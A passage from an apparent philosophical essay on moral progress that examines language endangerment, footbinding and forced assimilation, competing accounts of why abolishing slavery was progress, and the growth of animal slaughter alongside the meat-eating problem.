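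### How fast languages are disappearing

Languages are a hard case for Cowen because they develop slowly, and few people can learn ten of them as easily as they can listen to ten kinds of music. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) studied 6,511 languages, more than 90 per cent of all spoken languages. They tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, including number of speakers, national income, schooling, roads and climate. They also accounted for the tendency of related or neighbouring languages to be similarly endangered.

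About 37 per cent of the languages were losing speakers or had already lost them all. Languages that bordered on many others were less endangered on average, perhaps because people there speak several languages without giving up their own. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads and where people had spent more years at school. Income per person and life expectancy made no consistent difference.

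The finding about schooling is awkward for anyone who measures progress by the Human Development Index, which rises with years of schooling. But Bromham and colleagues cite research in which children taught partly in their first language did better at school overall and learned the national language just as well. Schools may therefore be able to educate children without replacing their languages. Bromham and colleagues' own study doesn't prove that schooling causes language loss, since its schooling figures are national averages and its best model explains only 34 per cent of the variation in language endangerment.

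Bromham and colleagues predict that the rate of language loss will at least triple within 40 years unless more children learn endangered languages. Otherwise, people would stop speaking at least 1,500 languages by the end of the century, a third of which have little or no written documentation.

A more famous figure is that a language dies every two weeks. Boissonneault and Hammarström (2026), in *What do we know about the language extinction rate?*, trace it to the linguist Michael Krauss, who guessed in 1992 that 3,000 of the world's 6,000 languages would disappear in the twenty-first century. In 2000 the linguist David Crystal calculated that this would mean losing a language about every two weeks. Others then repeated his illustration as if it were a measurement.

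Recorded losses suggest that four to nine languages a year have disappeared in recent decades, not 26. These counts are probably too low, because some languages vanished before linguists knew of them and others may have died out since anyone last checked. Boissonneault and Hammarström conclude that nobody knows the true rate.

The forecast by Bromham and colleagues could still be right despite the lower figures. Losing 1,500 languages in 80 years would mean losing about 19 a year, much faster than the recorded rate. But between about 1,160 and 1,660 languages already have no children learning them, according to the two catalogues that Boissonneault and Hammarström compare. Most of these will have no native speakers left by 2100 unless parents start passing them on again.

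How much variety this would destroy depends on the measure. If a language with 100 speakers disappears, D₀ falls by one, but D₁ for the whole world changes by less than one part in a million. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the range of grammars, comparing more than 2,400 languages by features such as word order and tense. If all the threatened languages disappeared, this range would shrink only moderately worldwide, because many of the surviving languages have grammars similar to those lost. In northern Australia and north-eastern South America it would fall to zero, because every indigenous language there is under threat.

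None of these measures suits every purpose. A linguist studying how grammar works loses the most when a language with unusual grammar disappears. But when a language with ordinary grammar disappears, its community still loses the songs and jokes that only its speakers understand.

### Footbinding and forced assimilation

Cultural variety is an unreliable sign of moral improvement, because it can fall when people begin to treat each other better. When footbinding ended in China, the world lost a distinctive custom that hardly anyone would want back. For centuries, families in much of the country had broken and bound their daughters' feet to keep them small, which often left the girls disabled for life. The sociologist Sidney Gamble found that in Ding county, south of Beijing, about 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but no girls born after 1919 did.

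Within Ding county, variety rose and then fell as foot-binding declined, although things got better for girls throughout. If bound and unbound feet count as two types, D₁ was about 1.06 among the oldest women. It would have reached 2 when half of the girls had bound feet, and it fell to 1 when none did.

Abolishing slavery also removed a practice that had taken many forms around the world. Such reforms make societies more alike in one respect but may leave them free to differ in others.

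Variety also falls when governments force people to assimilate. From the 1880s, Canada's government and churches sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, where staff often punished them for speaking their own languages. Bromham and colleagues note that their data cannot capture some causes of language loss, including such punishments and the separation of children from their parents. Ending footbinding also reduced variety, but it was an improvement, while the residential schools were a serious wrong.

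Governments can also do wrong by preserving variety. Cowen praises Bhutan for keeping its Buddhist art and beliefs alive, partly by charging tourists $200 a day. But in 1989 the Bhutanese government made northern dress compulsory in public and removed Nepali from schools in the south. By the mid-1990s, about 100,000 Nepali speakers who had fled or been expelled were living in refugee camps in Nepal. These policies helped keep Bhutan different from other countries by reducing variety within it.

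### The limit in UNESCO's declaration

UNESCO's members anticipated that people might defend cruel customs in the name of diversity. In Article 4 of the declaration, they agreed that "no one may invoke cultural diversity to infringe upon human rights". Article 5 adds that people should be able to express themselves in the language of their choice and follow their own cultural practices, as long as they respect human rights. Mill set a similar limit when he defended different ways of living "short of injury to others".

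These rules give the right answer in all three cases. Under them, footbinding is wrong because it injures girls, and the residential schools and Bhutan's policies are wrong because they stopped people from using their own languages. These judgments depend on what happened to people, and counting cultures would not help us reach them. If variety were the highest value, we would have to weigh the loss of footbinding against the girls' suffering. Under Article 4, the custom's contribution to variety cannot excuse the injury at all.

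One objection is that human rights come from a particular culture. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations against a declaration that expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. The worry was reasonable, since colonial governments had often called their own customs universal. The objection is less convincing when people reject a custom they live under. Chinese reformers as well as Western missionaries campaigned against footbinding, and thousands of Chinese families promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

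Rights don't settle every case. Suppose all the speakers of a small language freely decide to raise their children in a larger one. They wrong nobody, and the children still have the context of choice that Kymlicka thinks they need. Someone who believes variety is valuable for its own sake can regret the decision and offer to pay for teachers, dictionaries and recordings. But forcing the children to grow up speaking only the small language would limit their lives for the sake of a variety that mostly other people would enjoy.

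## The abolition of slavery

Almost everyone calls the end of slavery progress, even though it made societies more alike and, in some places, reduced output. Albersmeier notes in *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022) that philosophers cite abolition in Britain and the United States more often than any other example of moral progress. People who agree that it was progress still disagree about why, and about whether they can justify that judgement without assuming their own values.

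### How slavery ended

Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, slave ships carried about 12.5 million people from Africa towards the Americas, and nearly two million of them died on the voyage. Slavery itself was far older and had existed in most large societies. In 1791, slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their owners. They won their freedom within a few years, defeated the army Napoleon sent against them, and founded Haiti in 1804.

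The British Parliament banned the slave trade in March 1807, after nearly thirty years of campaigning, according to Walvin's *The Emancipation Movement in Britain* (2007). Hundreds of thousands of people in British colonies remained slaves. Many campaigners wanted to free them only gradually, and *Cambridge University in the Age of Atlantic Slavery* notes that the society they founded in 1823 had "Gradual Abolition" in its name. Slaves rebelled in Demerara that year and in Jamaica in 1831. Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the colonies in 1833. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, and paid the 800,000 slaves nothing. Most of them had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981.

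### Less sugar and less work

Britain also spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that between 1808 and 1867 Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign against the trade, which also cost it 1.8 per cent of its national income a year. The cost includes lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as naval patrols, so it depends partly on a guess about what the British would have earned by carrying on as before.

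The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when slavery was no longer profitable. If so, Britain sacrificed little by abolishing it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still thriving in 1807, and most economic historians have since agreed with him on that point.

Jamaica produced about half as much sugar in the early 1840s, after emancipation, as in the decade before 1834, partly because many freed people left the plantations to farm their own land. Owners had produced much of the lost sugar by whipping enslaved people to make them do work they did not want to do. Someone who thought activity good in itself would still have to count the loss against abolition.

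The judgement that abolition was progress doesn't depend on the number of people either. Copying everyone in Jamaica in 1833 would have doubled the number of slaves without changing their share of the population. In 1839 both figures were zero, and copying everyone would have left them at zero. Abolition is therefore progress by either measure, whereas judging progress on poverty requires choosing between them.

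The United States is a harder case for the total view. Its slave population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mostly through births. If those lives were worth living, someone with the total view has to call the increase an improvement, other things being equal. But someone with either the total or the average view can say that the same 4 million people would have lived far better if they had been free.

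### Whether liberal values won because they are true

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks people abolished slavery because it really was unjust. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. His evidence is a trend towards liberal values, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion. Over several centuries, people have turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and racial segregation, and have given women the vote.

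Huemer argues that chance can't explain this, because the changes fit together, continued in one direction for centuries and reached nearly every country. Biological evolution is too slow, since Americans did not lose a gene for racism in the 1960s. Perhaps slavery suited farms better than factories, but then it would be a coincidence that people turned against torture in the same period. His own explanation goes as follows:

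1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people were likely to come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people were likely to abolish slavery.

On this account, the injustice of slavery makes abolition predictable without itself pushing anyone into action. Huemer argues that some people in every generation see moral questions slightly more clearly than their neighbours. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's reform, later reformers could go further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are less biased than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or politicians.

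Huemer calls the trend toward liberal values progress from the beginning, but he doesn't need to. A defender of slavery could agree that values have become more liberal and regret it. Huemer treats the claim that slavery is unjust as a hypothesis, which he accepts because he thinks it best explains the trend.

It is doubtful that abolition shows people gradually getting better at seeing moral truths. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that a lasting and successful campaign against slavery began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect separate campaigns elsewhere. Huemer claims only that abolition was probable in the long run, and the British campaign may have spread too fast for another to start independently. Still, gradual improvement in moral understanding doesn't easily explain why slavery existed for thousands of years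 without such a campaign.

The number of countries that abolished slavery is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many did so under pressure. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil banned the trade within months.

Sauer rejects Huemer's argument for another reason. He thinks people in different cultures have always shared their most basic values, so there is no growing agreement for realism to explain. The debate over slavery partly fits this view, since slaveholders condemned theft and cruelty as readily as abolitionists did. But slaveholders denied that owning a person was theft or cruelty, and hardly anyone denies that now.

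### Reasons that were there all along

Thomas Nagel is also a realist, but in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023) he argues that moral progress sometimes means discovering a reason that has always applied, and sometimes means acting on a reason that became available only after ideas and institutions had developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel thinks nobody living under feudalism could have grasped the modern case for free speech, however well they reasoned. He treats the end of slavery as a discovery, because people resent being dominated and anyone can see that others have the same reason to resent it.

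Some people in the ancient world objected to slavery. Aristotle defended it but reported that some of his contemporaries thought it unjust because it rested on force. In the fourth century AD, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached that nobody could own a human being.

People can object to their own enslavement without objecting to slavery itself. In 1739 the Maroons of Jamaica, who had escaped from slavery or were descended from people who had, made a treaty with the British that recognised their freedom and required them to return future runaways. The idea that nobody anywhere should be a slave, and that a parliament could bring this about, may have depended on political developments in the way Nagel thinks free speech did.

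People also don't always act on the reasons they discover. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that many Britons believed the slave trade was wrong long before they did anything about it, and that concern for their honour finally moved them to act. If he is right, people's willingness to act improved more than their knowledge did in the years before 1807.

### What everyone affected could accept

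Philip Kitcher explains moral progress without appealing to independent moral facts. He thinks our ancestors invented morality to deal with "altruism failures", situations in which members of a group ignore each other's interests or wishes. Progress means solving such problems, and people can recognise it without knowing what a perfect society would look like. Resentment is a sign that there may be a problem. Kitcher tests a solution by asking whether everyone affected would accept it in an ideal conversation, in which they all knew the facts and sympathised with each other.

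A conversation about a Jamaican plantation would include the field workers, the owner and the people in Britain who bought the sugar. The workers would not agree to remain property. The owner would lose a fortune, but an owner who knew how the workers lived and sympathised with them could hardly insist on keeping them enslaved. Abolition therefore passes the test. It is much less clear that the £20 million in compensation passes, because the workers could ask why all of it went to the owners.

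A slaveholder would object that Kitcher decided the matter by inviting the slaves to take part on equal terms. I think this objection is largely right.

Slaveholders could solve altruism failures among themselves and leave their slaves out of the group. To explain why that isn't enough, Kitcher has to say that the slaves' wishes count too, which the slaveholders denied.

### Protest as evidence

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Elizabeth Anderson (2023) argues that if a society changed its norms through a process of learning, we have reason to think the new norms are better without having to assume so beforehand.

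Elizabeth Anderson thinks that power distorts moral judgement. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes American slaveholders who sincerely believed that their slaves were happier than northern wage workers. Moral argument rarely changed their minds. *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how some Protestants attacked slavery ever more forcefully while others defended it ever more idealistically. The slaves' behaviour was better evidence of whether they were happier than wage workers. They kept escaping to the north, and free workers did not come south in any numbers to be enslaved.

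Even opponents of slavery were biased. Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but his plan for abolition would have made most slaves wait decades for freedom, partly to save their owners from ruin.

Anderson compares protest to the precautions in a drug trial, where neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the real drug, so their hopes can't affect the result. Escapes, revolts, petitions and boycotts make it harder for powerful people to ignore objections. She claims that conclusions reached this way are more reliable, not that they are certain.

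People also learned by trying out alternatives. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines the systems of work that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In each place, freed people fought over the terms of their work and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for.

This account fits the end of slavery in the colonies in 1833 better than the 1807 ban on the slave trade. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, historians agree that the threat of slave uprisings played no major role in the ban, and opponents of the ban mentioned the threat far more often than supporters did. Most of the petitioners were free Britons. The rebellions in Demerara and Jamaica had more influence on the 1833 decision.

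Mass action can also serve a bad cause, since hundreds of thousands of men fought for the slave states in the American Civil War. Anderson can answer that progress depends on whether the least powerful get a hearing, not on how many people take part. That answer relies on her view that moral rules are rules everyone could agree to, and someone who believes that some people are natural masters would reject that view. But she has to assume less than Kitcher does, because the slaveholders made a factual claim that slaves were happy, and the slaves' escapes were evidence against it.

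### Including more people

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell see abolition as part of the extension of basic rights to all human beings. They also list other types of moral progress, several of which fit the history of abolition.

| Type of progress | Example from abolition |
|---|---|
| Better understanding of moral standing | The law began to treat as persons people it had treated as property |
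| Proper moralisation (coming to see something as a moral matter) | Slave trading went from an ordinary business to a disgrace |
| Better moral reasoning | Campaigners checked slaveholders' claims against the testimony of former slaves |
| Better moral motivation | Families stopped buying sugar grown by slaves |
| Better compliance with moral norms | Captains stopped carrying slaves |

The list helps to show where progress is incomplete. People's beliefs about slavery have improved more than their compliance with the laws against it. Slavery is no longer legal anywhere, but the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

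Buchanan and Powell also need a standard from somewhere else to say what counts as "better" or "proper". In the eighteenth century, Europeans began to condemn both the slave trade and masturbation, which they considered a grave danger. We need a prior view of what is wrong to say that only the slave trade should have become a moral matter.

### Starting from agreed cases

Jamieson suggests starting with cases before theory. He argues that any plausible measure of moral progress must count it as an improvement when people end war and slavery, reduce poverty and class privilege, extend liberty, give marginalised groups more power, and respect animals and nature. Several moral theories can explain why these are improvements. A utilitarian can object to slavery because of the suffering it causes, a Kantian because owners use people as mere tools, and Nussbaum because slaves lose nearly all the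 capabilities on her list.

Jamieson admits that his choice of cases may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. Societies that prize hierarchy or the life of a warrior do badly by his list, and their members might well reject it. This worry is less serious for slavery than for his other cases, because captives from many African societies, few of them liberal, resisted on the ships and plantations. Some came from societies that kept slaves and may not have opposed slavery in general, but they plainly didn't want to be enslaved themselves.

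Agreement on a view doesn't prove that it is correct. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that every group approves of its own values, so a change like abolition is a moral conversion and not moral progress. He allows that it may improve well-being or stability, which he regards as standards outside morality. Someone who accepts this can still prefer a world without slavery, but can't claim that a slaveholder's values were morally worse.

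### Progress as a story about Europe

Amy Allen's *The End of Progress* (2016) criticises philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth, who trust modern European values partly because they see those values as the outcome of a long learning process. Allen objects that this view vindicates Europe and makes everyone else a latecomer. Sodoma's *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life* quotes her claim that such readings of history and the West's "so-called civilizing mission" are "deeply intertwined".

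The history of abolition is strong evidence for Allen's view. When European governments met in Berlin in 1884–85 to agree on rules for colonising Africa, they promised to help suppress slavery there. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule over the Congo as a campaign against slave traders. His agents then forced the Congolese to collect rubber, taking hostages and killing people who refused. The usual story of abolition also gives Haiti too little credit. Albersmeier observes that philosophers who cite British and American abolition often don't mention other countries.

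The end of slavery was still an improvement. Leopold's critics condemned him because forcing people to work is wrong, which is also the reason for abolishing slavery. As Sodoma points out, Allen accepts that anyone who keeps some moral standards can judge some changes as better or worse. Allen advises people to "unlearn", which means questioning the history behind their certainties. Britons can do that and still think their ancestors were right to free the slaves.

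### Learning from a crisis

Rahel Jaeggi thinks we can keep the idea of progress without ranking societies by how closely they resemble Europe. In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2018), she treats a way of life as a set of attempts to solve problems. In a crisis, these attempts stop working. A society makes progress if its members understand what has gone wrong and change their practices accordingly, and it regresses if they prevent themselves from learning.

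The United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, but from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them, and Southern postmasters refused to deliver abolitionist pamphlets. By Jaeggi's standard, we can criticise this refusal to learn without comparing Americans with anyone else.

But slaveholders learned from crises too. After Nat Turner led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831, southern legislators made it harder for Black people to learn to read or to meet without white supervision. Jaeggi can say that these laws hid the problem without solving it. But the slaveholders saw the problem as rebellion while the slaves saw it as slavery, so Jaeggi still needs a reason to accept the slaves' description. She has one in the American case, because the Declaration of Independence said that all men are created equal, but not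 in a society whose members had never claimed to be equal.

### Room for different ways of life

Sodoma answers Allen by defending functional accounts of morality, on which moral rules serve a function and progress means serving it better. Kitcher thinks the function is to remedy altruism failures. David Wong thinks it is to help people cooperate and to bring order to each person's conflicting desires, and David Velleman thinks it is to help people understand one another. Two societies could serve any of these functions equally well with quite different rules, so both could keep improving without becoming more alike.

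Slavery is a hard test for such accounts. Everyone in a settled slave society may understand their role well, so it isn't obvious that abolition helped people to understand one another. Sodoma acknowledges that a functional account might approve of rules most people find immoral, and assumes that at least some version can avoid this. Kitcher's version can avoid it, provided the slaves count as members of the group.

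A ban on slavery leaves people free to live in many different ways. Many freed Jamaicans wanted small farms of their own, whereas many British abolitionists expected them to stay on the plantations and work for wages. The ban allowed both arrangements, and people didn't have to live like the British to be free.

### Security and prosperity

Some writers doubt that moral concern can expand very far, because they think evolution made humans loyal to their own group and suspicious of others. Buchanan and Powell reply that early human groups also traded, intermarried and formed alliances. They therefore think evolution left people able to be hostile or welcoming depending on their circumstances, and that people become more inclusive when they feel safe and reasonably well off. Britons in the late eighteenth century were richer and more secure than their ancestors, and they learned from a free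 press what happened on slave ships.

Huemer considers a similar hypothesis and finds no reason why such a trait should have evolved, but Buchanan and Powell's point about trade and alliances provides one. Huemer also objects that aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. This objection is harder to answer. Planters in the American South were also among the richest people in the country in 1860, and they went to war to keep their slaves. Prosperity is clearly not enough. It may help mainly when it is widely shared and doesn't come from the practice people are asked to give up.

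If Buchanan and Powell are right, economic growth is valuable as a means to moral progress as well as to health and comfort. This gives Cowen a further reason to favour growth, but it doesn't imply that more output or more people would be good without those effects. In their account, moral progress depends on how safe and well off each person feels, and a country can double its population without changing that. Their argument also doesn't excuse every source of growth. Some of the wealth that made Britons comfortable came from sugar that slaves had grown, and historians still disagree about how much.

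## Farmed animals

Abolition gave people who had been treated as property some of the protection that others already had. If we extend our concern further, to the animals people raise for food, the last two centuries look much less like progress. Karnofsky concludes that life since the Industrial Revolution has got better for humans but not for animals, and he calls factory farming "a massive negative development". He left the balance for all sentient beings off his charts because he found it too hard to judge.

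### How many animals people kill

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That was 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Most were chickens. Ducks came second, at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

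The total leaves out the roughly 7 billion male chicks that official statistics miss, according to *Defining a Farmed Animal* (Javanaud and Poore, 2026). Egg producers kill these chicks soon after hatching because they will never lay. The total also leaves out fish, which the FAO counts only by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 at between 78 and 171 billion, about nine times as many as in 1990.

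The best available figure for 1961 comes from *Lies, damn lies, and statistics* (2021), a summary of FAO records on the vegan blog There's an Elephant in the Room. It gives 2.70 land animals slaughtered for each person, or about 8.3 billion in all. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* gives 83 billion for 2022, ten times as many. The real increase may be somewhat smaller because the older records are incomplete for some species.

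We can split the increase into three parts:

animals killed = people × meat per person × animals killed per tonne of meat

The table combines the slaughter figures with results from an FAO report published in 2026. The meat-per-person figures come from Heath's *People eat six times as much chicken than 65 years ago* (2026). The last step uses total meat production from the Irish Farmers Journal's *Growth of chicken and pork as the meats of choice*.

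| Measure | 1961 | 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.1 billion | 8.0 billion | 2.6 times |
| Meat per person | 25 kg | 47 kg | 1.9 times |
| Animals killed per tonne of meat | 117 | 230 | 2.0 times |
| Land animals killed | 8.3 billion | 83 billion | 10 times |

If diets had stayed as they were in 1961, population growth would have raised the number to about 22 billion. If diets had changed as they did but the population had not grown, it would have been about 32 billion. Population growth therefore explains a good part of the increase, but changes in diet explain more.

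The number of animals killed per tonne of meat doubled because people switched to chicken. Poultry production rose from 7.5 million tonnes to 128.3 million, while beef production little more than doubled, and it takes well over a hundred chickens to yield as much meat as one cow. *Animal Lives Affected by Meat Consumption Trends in the G20 Countries* (van der Laan, Breeman and Scherer, 2024) found the same pattern in 19 large economies. The number of animals killed rose 9.3-fold while meat consumption rose 5.5-fold, even though farmers got more meat from each cow, pig and chicken than in 1961.

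Van der Laan and colleagues also weighted each animal by its brain mass or number of neurons, so that a chicken counts for less than a cow, and a pig counts for 0.027 of a human. With these weights, the increase is still 7.6-fold.

### Adding people and chickens together

These figures count animal deaths and give little information about how the animals lived. Most farmed animals die after 2 to 20 per cent of their natural lifespan, and many spend that time in crowded sheds. Chickens bred to grow fast often go lame. In an experiment published in 2000, lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, which suggests that the lame chickens were in pain. Beef cattle that spend most of their lives on pasture may have much better lives.

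Chickens raised for meat usually live for about six weeks, and roughly nine billion are alive at any time, slightly more than the number of people. Suppose the human population grows from 3 billion to 8 billion and average human welfare rises from 3 to 5, while the number of chickens alive grows from 1 billion to 9 billion. The table shows how the result depends on the welfare level we assign to each chicken. The welfare levels are invented, and totals are in billions.

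| Welfare of each chicken | Total before | Total after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 49 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| −1 | 8 | 31 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| −4 | 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

If the chickens' lives are slightly good, both total and average welfare rise. If their lives are slightly bad, the total nearly quadruples but the average falls, even though people live better than before and the chickens live no worse. If their lives are very bad, both fall. Nobody has a reliable way to compare a chicken's welfare with a person's, so Karnofsky seems right to refuse to draw the combined chart.

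Pinker's trends still hold as long as he specifies that they describe human progress. But if animals count at all, evidence that people live better is not enough to establish that the world has become better.

### The pig's bargain

People have long argued that farming is good for the animals. In 1896 the English writer Leslie Stephen said that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Without that demand there would be hardly any pigs, so Stephen thought farming benefits the pig even though it dies early. *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* (Heikkinen, 2025) quotes the philosopher D. G. Ritchie making the same point about sheep and cattle.

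Henry Salt, a campaigner for animals, answered them that December. In *The Philosopher and the Pig*, he wrote that nobody can show that being born is an advantage to the pig, so nobody can use it to strike a bargain with the pig. Salt later named the argument the "logic of the larder" and gave two objections to it. The first was that slave-breeders had used the same excuse, and that it would let parents treat their children almost any way they liked in return for giving them life. The second was that the argument compares existing with not existing, as if someone waiting to be born could be better or worse off. He also mocked the idea in a poem, *The Cry of the Might Have Been*, in which a chorus of unborn pigs complains that vegetarians have robbed them of their chance to be fattened and killed.

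The comparison with slavery defeats the idea that animals owe us something for having been born. Once a pig exists, the farmer can treat it well or badly, and having bred it doesn't excuse treating it badly. But the total view doesn't depend on animals owing us anything. Someone who holds it can say that adding a pig with a good life improves the world and that giving the same pig a better life would improve it more.

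Salt's point about the unborn also does more damage to Stephen's argument than to the total view. Stephen's argument requires that the pig gained something by coming into existence, whereas the total view only compares a world that contains a contented pig with one that doesn't. Heikkinen adds that some lives seem so bad that never existing would be better, which makes it hard to explain why other lives couldn't be better than never existing.

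Stephen's argument applies the premise that more lives are better to pigs, so its implications depend on how the pigs live. If their lives are good, a world that gives up bacon loses something of value. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped start the modern animal movement, now accepts that eating some meat may be permissible if it leads to happy animals and farmers replace those they kill with equally happy ones. Even then, according to Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan, whom Heikkinen cites, buying meat is very unlikely to be the most effective way to spend money on increasing welfare.

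If the animals' lives are bad, the same argument counts against farming them, because the demand for bacon makes the world worse with every pig it adds. Stephen could picture a pig in a cottage yard, but most of the land animals people now kill are chickens, and a great many of them spend their lives in sheds. The case for farming is even weaker for someone with the neutrality intuition, who thinks that adding good lives doesn't make the world better, though adding bad ones still makes it worse. On that view, breeding more animals is at best neutral.

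The philosopher Abelard Podgorski defends eating meat without assuming that more lives are better. A shopper who buys a chicken breast can't help the bird it came from, which is already dead. The purchase only leads farmers to breed more chickens later, and if those chickens' lives are worth living, they have no complaint against the shopper, because without the purchase they wouldn't exist. They do have a complaint against the farmer, who could have bred them and treated them better. Podgorski compares this to buying a bar of chocolate knowing that the purchase will cause the birth of a boy whose family will mistreat him but who will still be glad to be alive, which he thinks is permissible.

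Heikkinen replies that this would make milk worse than meat, which is an awkward result for vegetarians who eat dairy. Dairy cows live for several years, so demand for milk can lead a farmer to make an existing cow pregnant again, and that cow has grounds for complaint. Podgorski's defence also has a more basic limit here. Even if it works, it shows only that diners wrong no animal by their purchases, and more farming could still fail to make the world better.

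### More concern and more slaughter

Many people now say they want farmed animals to have better lives. In a 2023 European Union survey, 84 per cent of respondents thought farmed animals in their country should have more protection. In 2018, about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. A 1998 EU directive requires member states to protect farmed animals, including fish, from "unnecessary pain, suffering, or injury".

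The laws have large gaps, as Javanaud and Poore show. The EU directive excludes all invertebrates, although farmers now raise huge numbers of shrimp and other crustaceans. In the United States, the federal Animal Welfare Act largely excludes animals raised for food, and the federal law on humane slaughter covers cattle, pigs and sheep but not poultry or fish. Poultry make up well over nine-tenths of the land animals Americans kill.

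Van der Laan and colleagues expect Britain, France and Italy to eat less meat in 2030 than in 2020 but to kill more animals for it, because chicken is replacing other meat. Someone who switches from beef to chicken for the sake of the climate may be responsible for many more deaths than before. Van der Laan and colleagues also suggest that concern has had so little effect because shoppers avoid connecting meat with animals and governments fear the public's reaction if they interfere.

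Whether all this is moral progress depends on what we measure. If moral progress means truer beliefs, there has probably been some, since more people accept that a hen's suffering matters. If it means better norms, there has been some too, though mostly in Europe and mostly in formal rules rather than in practice. If it means better outcomes, things have almost certainly got worse, because far more animals now live in conditions that most people would condemn if they saw them. Buchanan and Powell's list of types of progress allows for mixed results, but it gives no way to combine them into an overall judgment. If we measured only beliefs, we could find steady moral improvement the whole time factory farming was spreading across the world.

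Beliefs about farmed animals may change before practices do, as opposition to slavery in the United States grew while slavery itself was still growing. But chickens can't rebel or testify as slaves did, so they depend on people who have an interest in cheap food. In July 2026 the OECD and the FAO forecast that world meat consumption would rise by 12 per cent by 2035, according to 3tres3's *Global meat consumption growth to slow over next decade* (2026).

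### Whether more people means more suffering

If people cause animals to suffer, more people may cause more suffering. Saving lives or reducing poverty may also lead people to eat more animals, and the harm to the animals could outweigh the benefit to the people. The EA Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, calls this worry the meat-eating problem. An online post first set it out explicitly in 2009.

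By a rough calculation, a person who lives to the world average of about 73 accounts for nearly 800 land animals at the 2024 rate. If all of them were chickens that lived for six weeks, their lives would total about 90 years. On the total view, the person's existence would then make the world worse if a year in a shed is more than about 80 per cent as bad for a chicken as an average year is good for a person. If a chicken's suffering counted for only 0.027 of a person's, the weight that van der Laan and colleagues give to pigs, the chicken's year would have to be about thirty times as bad as the person's is good. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much chickens feel and how much that matters. Counting fish would make the argument stronger.

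The argument is harder to resist for someone with the neutrality intuition. On the total view, the value of a good human life helps offset the animals' suffering, but if additional good lives count for nothing, only benefits to others can do so. Spears and Geruso's case against a shrinking population also looks weaker once animals count, since they treat additional people as additional good and say little about what those people eat.

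One reply is that more people would end factory farming sooner, for example by inventing cheap meat that doesn't come from animals. As in Kuruc's argument about cures, extra people would bring forward both the meat-eating and the remedy, so the number of animals that suffer in the meantime would stay the same. This works only if the remedy is certain to arrive and its timing depends on how many people there are. A few specialists will probably do most of the work, so extra people may not speed it up much. If factory farming ends through a political decision that would come on the same date anyway, the extra people add to the suffering.

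Another reply is that more people may mean fewer wild animals, because farms and cities replace forests and grassland. Most wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predators. Having fewer of them could be an improvement that outweighs the harm to farmed animals if wild animals' lives are mostly bad, but it strengthens the original argument if their lives are mostly good. Nobody knows which is true, and some wild animals, especially insects, are so numerous that a small change in the assumptions reverses the answer.

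We can reject the idea that we should let people die to spare chickens without relying on either reply. A judgement about which outcome is better doesn't settle what we owe to a sick child, and most people think we have to save the child even if they will grow up to eat meat. There are also better ways to help the chickens. If today's population went back to the diet of 1961, the number of land animals killed each year would fall by about three-quarters. If diets stayed the same and the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, the same reduction would take more than 130 years.
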